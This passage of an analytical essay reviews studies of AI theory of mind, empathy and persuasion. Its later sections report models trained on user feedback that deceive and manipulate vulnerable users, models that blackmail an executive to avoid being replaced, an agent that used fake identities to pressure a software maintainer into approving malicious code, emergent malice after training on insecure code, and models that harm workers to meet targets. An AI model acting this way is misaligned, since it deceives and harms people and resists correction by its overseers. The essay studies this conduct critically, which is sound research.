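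The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level zero, one or two. GPT-5 outperformed people by about 1.6 standard deviations, a large difference. People did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated, whereas GPT-5 did better. It also identified its opponent's level more accurately, according to a statistical model that Sohail and colleagues fitted to the choices. But the conditions favoured GPT-5, which saw the last ten rounds before each choice and had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose and had to rely on memory. Every opponent in both games was a program, so neither game tests whether a model can predict someone who is tired, proud or frightened.

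### From answering questions to acting on the answers

Knowing what someone believes is less demanding than getting them to believe something. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) measured both with the same scenarios. In the acting version, a model had to create given beliefs in a group of characters by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, it could let him see the machine there, send him out and then move it. Some goals were about beliefs about beliefs, such as what Liam thinks Ava thinks. In the question version, the model read a story in which these events had already happened and answered questions about who believed what.

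There were 600 tasks, 440 of which involved at least one false belief. From the counts that Slater and colleagues give, the four strongest models passed these shares of the 440:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Created all the beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The four models scored almost the same on answering questions, with GPT-5 last, but GPT-5 was far better at acting to create the required beliefs. It was also the only model that did better than the 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag version of the task. GPT-5 created the required beliefs in 74 tasks where it had got at least one question wrong, and failed to create them in 62 where it had answered every question correctly.

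GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's did depending on whether the same problem was set at a hotel, a hospital or a wedding. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on associations between words rather than a single general ability. The characters also had no wishes of their own and did whatever the model told them, whereas a real manager might refuse to leave the room or wonder why the AI wanted her to. Slater and colleagues say that their results can't show how models would handle desires, intentions or feelings.

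An older experiment did include desires. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), 124 people and several language models tried to persuade a partner to choose one of three proposals. The partner was a program that chose rationally based on its information and preferences, and described both if asked. The persuader could win only by disclosing some facts and withholding others. When persuaders were shown the partner's information and preferences, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the time and people won 22%. When they had to ask for them, people won 29% of the time, 11 points more than o1-preview, whose result was not reliably better than chance.

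The o1-preview model could use knowledge of a mind far better than people could, but often failed to obtain it. People asked about everything their partner knew and wanted in around 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. Because o1-preview dates from 2024, the result is weak evidence of how current models would do. It still suggests that a test can miss this failure if it gives the model a description of the other person. The warehouse AI might reason very well from a file on the manager but never ask her why she keeps refusing.

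### Recognising feelings and reporting them

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave eleven models from 2024 or earlier several tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model reads about a situation and picks the emotion it would cause. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 80%, while 118 psychology students in an earlier study had averaged 71%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to the students' average. These scores are decent evidence that a model can identify common emotions from a written description about as well as educated adults.

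Williams and Rosman's other comparisons don't fully support their conclusion that large models "consistently outperformed humans" on cognitive empathy. Three models got perfect scores on a test about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, but the people they outscored were children, and the best-scoring group was eight-year-olds. Results varied widely in a test that uses photographs of people's eyes, with GPT-4o recognising happiness 94% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 6%. GPT-4o averaged 83% overall, which was not significantly different from the 67% averaged by a group of master's students, and it was worse than the students at recognising fear.

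Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people how often they react in certain ways, such as getting upset when others are treated badly. GPT-4o scored 14 out of 64, while psychology undergraduates average about 44. Williams and Rosman take this as a sign that language models lack genuine emotional experience.

The scores can't support that. Five of the eleven models scored exactly 0, which would require choosing the most callous answer to all 16 items. Half of the items describe a lack of empathy and are scored in reverse, so a model that answered "never" to everything would get 32. It's more likely that these five models declined to answer or said that the statements didn't apply to them, and that the scoring treated this as an absence of empathy. Even GPT-4o scored far below 32.

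Better scoring wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the questionnaire relies on self-report. Someone who is often moved by other people's troubles can remember this and say so, although Williams and Rosman acknowledge that researchers question such reports even in people. A language model's statements about itself depend heavily on how its developers trained it to talk. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues report in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) that ChatGPT expressed sorrow at their worries and joy at their successes, but also told them that it can't share feelings the way humans do. If they had instructed it to play a doting grandmother, it would probably have scored near the top of the questionnaire's scale. Neither that score nor the one it would get without the instruction would show what, if anything, it feels. Studies of a model's internal activity at least don't depend on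 what the model says about itself.

### Whether people feel understood

Readers often judge AI replies to be more empathetic than human ones. Inzlicht and colleagues discuss a study of medical questions on an internet forum, in which health professionals thought that ChatGPT had a better bedside manner than the doctors who answered. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) also cites evidence that AI systems can seem more empathetic than human practitioners, at least in text. This doesn't mean that the doctors cared less, since doctors often have too much else to do, as Williams and Rosman point out. The judges in the forum study were also not the patients, and the replies they preferred might have done little for the patients themselves.

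Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, cite a 2025 study by Wenger and colleagues as evidence that AI-written replies can be more moving than human ones, but that people resist them once they know the source. This resistance can be reasonable rather than prejudiced, even when the words are the same, because a message of sympathy is also evidence about its sender. If a colleague writes to the manager that he was sorry to hear about the accident, she learns that he thought about her and took the trouble to write. If she then finds out that a program sends the same message to everyone who files an accident report, she has good reason to value it less.

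She may conclude from the label that the sender felt nothing, made no effort, or doesn't care what happens to her. An experiment that changes only the label can't show which of these matters. Researchers could learn more by adding a message from a person whose job is to send sympathetic replies from a script. If people valued that message as little as the AI's, the reason would seem to be a lack of effort or personal interest, since the person who sent it is capable of feeling.

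Some people benefit from talking to a chatbot even when they know it is one. Inzlicht and colleagues mention Replika, a companion chatbot with two million users at the time, some of whom regarded it as a boyfriend or girlfriend. They also cite research in which people told virtual agents more about themselves than they told other people, because they worried less about being judged. People also felt just as good after confiding in a chatbot as in a person. For someone who mainly wants to talk without embarrassment, a listener that feels nothing may even be an advantage.

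### Whether unfelt empathy counts

Some philosophers object that empathy without feeling isn't empathy. Brittney Currie reviews several accounts of this kind in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* (2026). The primatologist Frans de Waal held that without an emotional component we would be like Mr. Spock in *Star Trek*, always wondering why others feel as they say they do. The philosopher Olivia Bailey thinks that empathy gives us a special kind of understanding, in which we make sense of another person's emotion through a feeling of our own. Currie herself argues that people can't empathise with ChatGPT, because it has no emotions, values or interests for them to understand. She leaves open whether chatbots can empathise with us.

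De Waal's remark about Spock is partly a claim about prediction, and the test results count against that part. A system can be good at saying what people feel and why, whether or not it has feelings. Bailey's account is harder to test. If understanding an emotion means making sense of it through a feeling of one's own, then a machine without feelings can't do it, however accurate its predictions. But that conclusion follows from the definition and doesn't show what people would lose by dealing with such a machine.

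Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) consider this loss in health care in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) summarises the argument made by them and others. In therapy or the long-term treatment of chronic illness, patients who feel cared for tend to do better. According to this argument, they need to perceive that the carer is genuinely motivated to help, because the carer thinks and feels that their well-being matters in itself. Some writers add that patients must sense real and fitting feelings in response to their joy and suffering. The 2024 paper contrasts this with an AI care assistant, from which patients may need only practical help.

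If patients only need to *perceive* a caring person, a good enough imitation would do. The obstacle would then be technical, and later models might overcome it. To establish an obstacle in principle, the argument needs the further premise that the care must be real. The most natural support for this premise is that deceiving patients is wrong. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) grants that AI may match people at recognising emotions, but says that any claim by a current AI to share an experience is untruthful, however well worded. *Why care resists coding* (2026) makes the related complaint that simulated feeling can copy the outward signs of empathy without its moral basis.

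Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help the people who receive them, and explicitly decline to debate whether AI can be empathetic. They think such expressions could often help, and they see advantages in a helper that doesn't share anyone's pain, which isn't surprising, since one of them is Paul Bloom. In their informal trials, ChatGPT's sympathy didn't wane, and it didn't favour one ethnic or religious group over another or break rules of fairness to benefit the person it was comforting. This is a good case for using such systems, but a critic can accept all these benefits and still deny that the system has empathy.

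*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that requiring an AI to feel something holds it to a higher standard than health care normally applies, since the profession usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. That seems a fair point about consistency. Many good nurses don't share each patient's fear. But a nurse who doesn't share it may still want the patient to get well. The professional definition takes that motive for granted because human carers usually have it, whereas in an AI the motive is what is most in doubt.

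Both sides agree that people should know when they are talking to an AI. Inzlicht and colleagues call hiding this dishonest and manipulative, and Landes and Everett, who regard AI empathy as "fake empathy", also think ethics requires disclosure. Patients would therefore know that the words came from an AI, and some would value them less. This makes ratings by people who don't know the source a poor guide to how well AI empathy would work in practice.

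Inzlicht and colleagues also worry about sympathy that is too easy to get. People who are used to a listener that never tires may become impatient with friends who do, and a system that validates everything might encourage someone who wants to exploit his partner. Someone who wants a friend's understanding may also want the friend's judgement, even if the friend sometimes refuses to take his side. An AI doesn't need feelings to offer such judgement, but its developers would have to reward it for something other than pleasing people.

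Requiring a carer to be genuinely motivated is different from requiring the carer to feel something, although arguments for human carers usually combine the two. An AI with a patient's welfare among its final goals might meet the first requirement without feeling anything. It could then truthfully tell her that it wants her to recover, but not that it shares her sorrow. For patients who want only genuine motivation, this would be enough if they had good evidence that the AI had that goal. Others want to be understood by someone who has also suffered. An AI that serves their preferences can't satisfy this one itself, but it could help them meet someone who can, for example by arranging a warehouse manager's rota so that she has lunch with a driver who was in an accident last year.

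## What AI systems have done with their understanding of people

The four views also predict different behaviour from a system that understands people and would gain by exploiting them. If understanding is only a tool, the system should exploit anyone it can. If understanding brings concern, the system should sometimes hold back, even when that lowers its score. On the third and fourth views, it should hold back only if its designers gave it a feeling or a goal that favours people.

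A system's attitude to people is clearest from how it behaves when it has something to lose. A caring system gives up part of its score to protect someone, and a hostile one harms people even when it gains nothing else by doing so.

### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Developers can train a language model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from this. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, to win approval from users simulated by language models. Some of these users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Others wanted to book a ticket while the booking tool was failing, wondered whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics.

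Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence and left out the risks of harmful choices. When a booking failed, it sometimes told the user that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes tried to talk him out of the trip, for example by asking whether he really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded answers like these. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only a minority of users reward encouragement of their harmful habits. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

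The model had very little to gain by telling the two groups apart. Suppose approval scores 1 and disapproval −1, the 2% of users who are dependent approve only of encouragement, and the rest approve only of sensible advice. A model that gives everyone sensible advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while one that can tell them apart can average 1. The gain is only 0.04, but the model still learned to distinguish the groups during training.

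It also took little understanding, because the model could link a description of someone's character to a reward without working out what that person believed or wanted. Williams and colleagues report the same result even when the notes don't say that the user is gullible. The model can therefore pick up other cues, but it may still have been matching those cues to rewards.

Indifference explains this behaviour best. The dependent users probably needed good advice most, so a model that cared about its users would have been most careful with them. The reward accounts for both the harm and the good advice, so there is no need to assume hostility.

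Williams and colleagues let one of the trained models write private notes before answering. In them, the model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often proposed deceiving users for their own good. It rarely gave a harmful motive without such an appeal. The training hadn't involved any notes, yet the model came to use them to defend whatever behavior the training had rewarded. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Whether or not it does, a model can write about someone's welfare while doing what a caring agent would avoid.

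Attempts to prevent the manipulation worked only partly. Even when ordinary safety training made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model still learned much of the harmful behaviour, though it scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. This weakens the case of the reader of Byrnes's essay who hoped that a fixed share of character training would preserve an AI's values, although general safety data may be a poor substitute for training aimed at character. Another attempt used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

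Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad answers. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave badly. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce bad behavior, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

### Using an executive's secret

Williams and colleagues rewarded their model for manipulating people. Anthropic gave models no such training for its blackmail test, published in June 2025 as "Agentic Misalignment". In that test, an email assistant can use an executive's affair to stop him from replacing it. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

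To make the threat, a model had to understand more than the therapy chatbot did. It had to recognise that the executive wanted to hide the affair and would probably give up his plan to keep it hidden. It then used this against him. A model that wanted him to suffer could have told everyone, as Claude did when researchers strongly activated its "angry" vector. Blackmail works only if the model keeps the secret while he complies, so it fits indifference better than hostility.

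The main criticism of the test is that it was contrived. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, cite critics who stress that such behaviour has appeared in constructed experiments rather than in everyday use. In a more extreme variant, the models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic itself called that setup "extremely contrived", according to Fortune.

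This is a strong objection to treating 96% as an estimate of how often an AI assistant would blackmail a real person. It also raises the possibility that the models recognised a familiar plot and continued it. But people who hold the first view claim that an AI which understands people and has no concern for them will use that understanding against them when that is to its advantage, not that such situations are common. A contrived case can test that claim, provided the model treats the case as real.

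### Why later Claude models stopped

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the test. These figures are the company's own and cover only its models. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from pretraining and the training that followed did too little to discourage it. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats without tools.

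Anthropic then compared ways of correcting the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. It measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on examples in which the AI resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included an explanation of the values behind the decision, the rate fell to 3%.

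In a third set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model never faced a dilemma itself in these examples, but training on them still changed how it acted when it did face one. This set worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much data.

This gives some support to Millidge's hope that designers could use shared representations of oneself and others as a "natural hook". The support is limited because the model's designers chose which advice to reward. If they had rewarded advice on how to exploit colleagues, the same connection might have made the model worse.

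A model can also pass a test without behaving much differently in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The advice examples are better evidence of a general change because they didn't resemble the test. Anthropic says its methods still can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Even a model that consistently refuses to blackmail people could be following a rule against blackmail rather than acting out of concern for the victim.

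### Persuading people on instruction

An AI can also influence people because someone has told it to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually large study, with 6,923 people taking part in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

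| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

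In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation about something unrelated. Talking to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

The best explanation for these results is that the AI made more factual claims, not that it understands people better than professional persuaders do. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it lost its entire lead over the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Human persuaders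 who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

An AI can therefore sway people without an especially good grasp of their minds. This weakens the case for keeping AIs ignorant of human psychology to prevent manipulation, since a large supply of arguments may be enough. An AI still needs some understanding of people to choose relevant arguments. In the donation experiment, people who talked to the AI also rated its empathy higher than people who talked to the canvassers rated theirs.

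The effects mostly faded. Among people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Because the AI was following instructions, it could have succeeded whether it cared about its listeners, was indifferent to them or was hostile. Its accuracy would be more informative, since an agent that cared about its listeners would try not to mislead them. Some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. But a false claim may be an honest mistake, and listeners' impressions are little help in telling, because whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to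 the proportion of false claims (*r* = 0.05). An experiment could better distinguish these attitudes by telling an AI to argue for something that would clearly harm the listener and measuring how often it refused.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

During a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real person without instructions to do so. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm.

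AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one connected line of activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the models differed from the versions the public uses. Nobody had either told the agents to deceive people or forbidden it.

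The maintainer's position was much like the warehouse manager's. The agent needed approval for its approach to the task, so it learned about the people who could give it and tried to influence one of them. AISI concludes that it did this to complete the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, but in others it had what it needed and still broke the rules. There is no sign that it wanted to hurt the maintainer, and indifference is the most natural explanation.

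That explanation depends on what the agent thought was happening. AISI can't say when the agent realised that its actions affected the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. An agent that took the maintainer for a character in a test might behave differently towards someone it knew to be real. The incident still adds to the evidence from the blackmail test, because this time the person and the software project existed. The model also came from a developer whose earlier models had stopped blackmailing people in the developer's own test, so progress on that test may not carry over to every setting.

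### Malice after training on bad code

Indifference can explain the harm in all these cases, but it cannot explain what Betley and colleagues found in 2025. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with deliberate security flaws, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When narrow training on something harmful makes a model misbehave broadly, the effect is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found it under other conditions, including reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

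An indifferent agent would have no reason to behave like this. If Yudkowsky's paperclip maker could get more paperclips by writing bad code, it would write bad code and remain pleasant about everything else, because spiteful remarks would only turn people against it.

The leading explanation is that a language model learns about many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on insecure code changes which one it plays. As *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it, writing insecure code fits a malicious, subversive or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant.

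A calculation with invented numbers shows how a narrow piece of evidence could have such a broad effect. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it should write as a helpful assistant and 1% sure that it should write as a malicious character. The assistant would insert a deliberate flaw in 0.1% of programs and the malicious character in 50%. After one flawed program, the probability of the malicious character is:

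0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

Training a network may have a similar result, though it isn't literally this calculation. The network also picks up the malicious character's other habits, including how that character talks about people.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing the network's internal activity before and after the training. They identified several patterns that correspond to badly behaved characters. One, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect on the misbehaviour, and researchers can make the misbehaviour stronger or weaker by adjusting this feature. In pretraining text, it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

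Language models complicate the prediction that an advanced AI will be indifferent to people by default. Byrnes traces human spite to an inborn drive, which a machine would have only if someone built it in. But a language model can learn how spiteful people talk and act the same way it learns how kind people do, because predicting human text well requires both. In learning to understand people well enough to comfort them, the model therefore also learns how to be cruel, and further training can accidentally make it behave that way.

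Malicious answers don't establish that a model is hostile in the strict sense, just as warm answers don't establish that it cares. Establishing hostility would require evidence that the model works to harm people across different situations and gives up other things to do so. Several findings suggest that the misbehaviour is less settled than that. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would later produce bad answers. Wang and colleagues found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

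Training on insecure code may also damage a model's grasp of character in general. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that when researchers asked a model to take on different characters, its internal activity varied in fewer ways after this training than after training on secure code. If so, some of the apparent malice comes from a weaker ability to keep characters distinct. A model that can act on the world may still do damage while playing a malicious character, whether or not the role would last.

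### Learned patterns or motives

Sornette and colleagues think it is a mistake to interpret blackmail by a language model as a sign of malice or bad character. They say the model learns how people deal with one another from laws, contracts, negotiations, conflicts and everyday conversation. They use a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorts relationships into four types: sharing within a group, authority and obedience, balanced exchange between equals, and market exchange at a price. Blackmail combines authority with market exchange, because the blackmailer uses power over someone and sets a price for silence. They place it on the same scale as ultimatums and take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

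Most human dealings are cooperative, so a model usually cooperates too, and training on human ratings makes cooperation more likely. But this training changes how often the model uses each pattern of behavior without removing any of them. When a model has power over someone and faces a threat, it becomes more likely to use coercion, because people in that position often do.

This account explains why a model without any built-in spite can behave spitefully, and why the same model can be helpful one day and threatening the next. It is harder to say what the account rules out, since people have behaved in almost every way at some point in history. Researchers could test it more easily by placing people in the same fictional office and comparing their choices with the models'. If far fewer than 96% of people chose blackmail, what people normally do wouldn't be enough to explain the models' behavior.

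Anthropic suspects a more specific source for the blackmail, internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the models were copying fictional machines rather than human negotiators. Anthropic found that training on descriptions of Claude's intended character, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though the material had nothing to do with the scenario. This fits the idea that the model was following a picture of what AIs are like, though good examples might have reduced the blackmail whatever its cause.

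Sornette and colleagues also think the idea that constraints could completely eliminate such behaviour is largely an illusion. Later Claude models' perfect scores count against the simplest version of that claim, but not against the more careful version that restraint is fragile and depends on the situation. Sonnet 4.5's uneven record and the maintainer incident fit the more careful version.

A learned pattern may still be a motive, since people learn many of their motives too. If a pattern makes a system pursue the same result in new situations and find new ways around obstacles, it functions as a goal, whatever its origin. The Next Web (2026) similarly objects that an AI only playing an evil AI is not very different from an evil AI. The difference doesn't matter to the person it threatens, but it does matter to a developer, because changing which role a model plays may take only a few hundred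 examples, while a goal that the system protects would be much harder to change.

### Protecting people at a cost to the task

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would protect people when that meant doing worse at an assigned job. Each model played a manager with a goal, such as a higher crop yield, and chose between two options. One achieved the goal but harmed people, for instance by causing minor injuries among farm workers. The other harmed nobody but gave worse results. To increase the pressure, a scenario could include a threat to shut down an AI that missed its targets, or a statement that competitors were already using the harmful method.

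A model might avoid the harmful option just because it avoids anything that sounds bad. Simhi and colleagues therefore added scenarios in which that option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. A sensible manager would accept that damage. The table shows how often some of the models gave up the goal in each kind of scenario, and the difference. The figures for objects include the few answers in which a model made no clear choice.

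| Model | To protect people | To protect objects | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 87.2% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 (low reasoning effort) | 88.7% | 58.5% | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 15.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 2.7% | 41.4 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 20.5% | 2.6% | 17.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9% | 1.7% | 5.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most protective of people, but it was nearly as protective of furniture, so most of its restraint could come from a general aversion to damage. GPT-4o harmed people more often than not, yet it distinguished between people and objects much more sharply. The difference between how a model treated people and objects is only a rough measure of concern, since the two sets of scenarios weren't identical. Still, every model in the table protected people at least slightly more than objects, which would be surprising if they were purely indifferent.

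The models also became more protective when the harmful option affected 15% of people instead of 5%. A fixed rule against harming anyone wouldn't produce that pattern, but giving some weight to people's welfare would. Several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, weighed people's welfare against doing the job, since they chose the harmful option more often when it brought a larger benefit. When Simhi and colleagues added a prompt stressing the importance of the goal, some models became more than ten percentage points less protective.

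The models that chose to injure the workers understood that the workers would be hurt. When Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was harmful, the models' answers matched human judgements. This is direct evidence that a language model can recognise harm to people without giving it much weight. Some models did give it weight, even under pressure to do otherwise, so an assigned goal doesn't necessarily override everything that training has taught a model about treating people well.

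All of these choices were hypothetical, and a model that picks the kinder option on a list may act differently when it has to devise its own plan. Claude Sonnet 4 protected people in 96% of the manager scenarios but misbehaved in 22% of Anthropic's tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing. Anthropic attributed the blackmail to early training in good behaviour that consisted mostly of chats. That might also account for the gap between these results, because choosing between two labelled options is much closer to a chat than to working through a company's email.

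Anthropic has also tested whether good behaviour lasts through further training. It gave copies of a smaller model different amounts of training in Claude's intended character, then put them all through reinforcement learning. The copies that started out better stayed better, both at avoiding harm and at what Anthropic calls "actively admirable behavior". But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. A harder test would be to reward the model only for its task, such as scoring a warehouse AI on pallets alone, and then check whether it still held back a request for the manager's sake.
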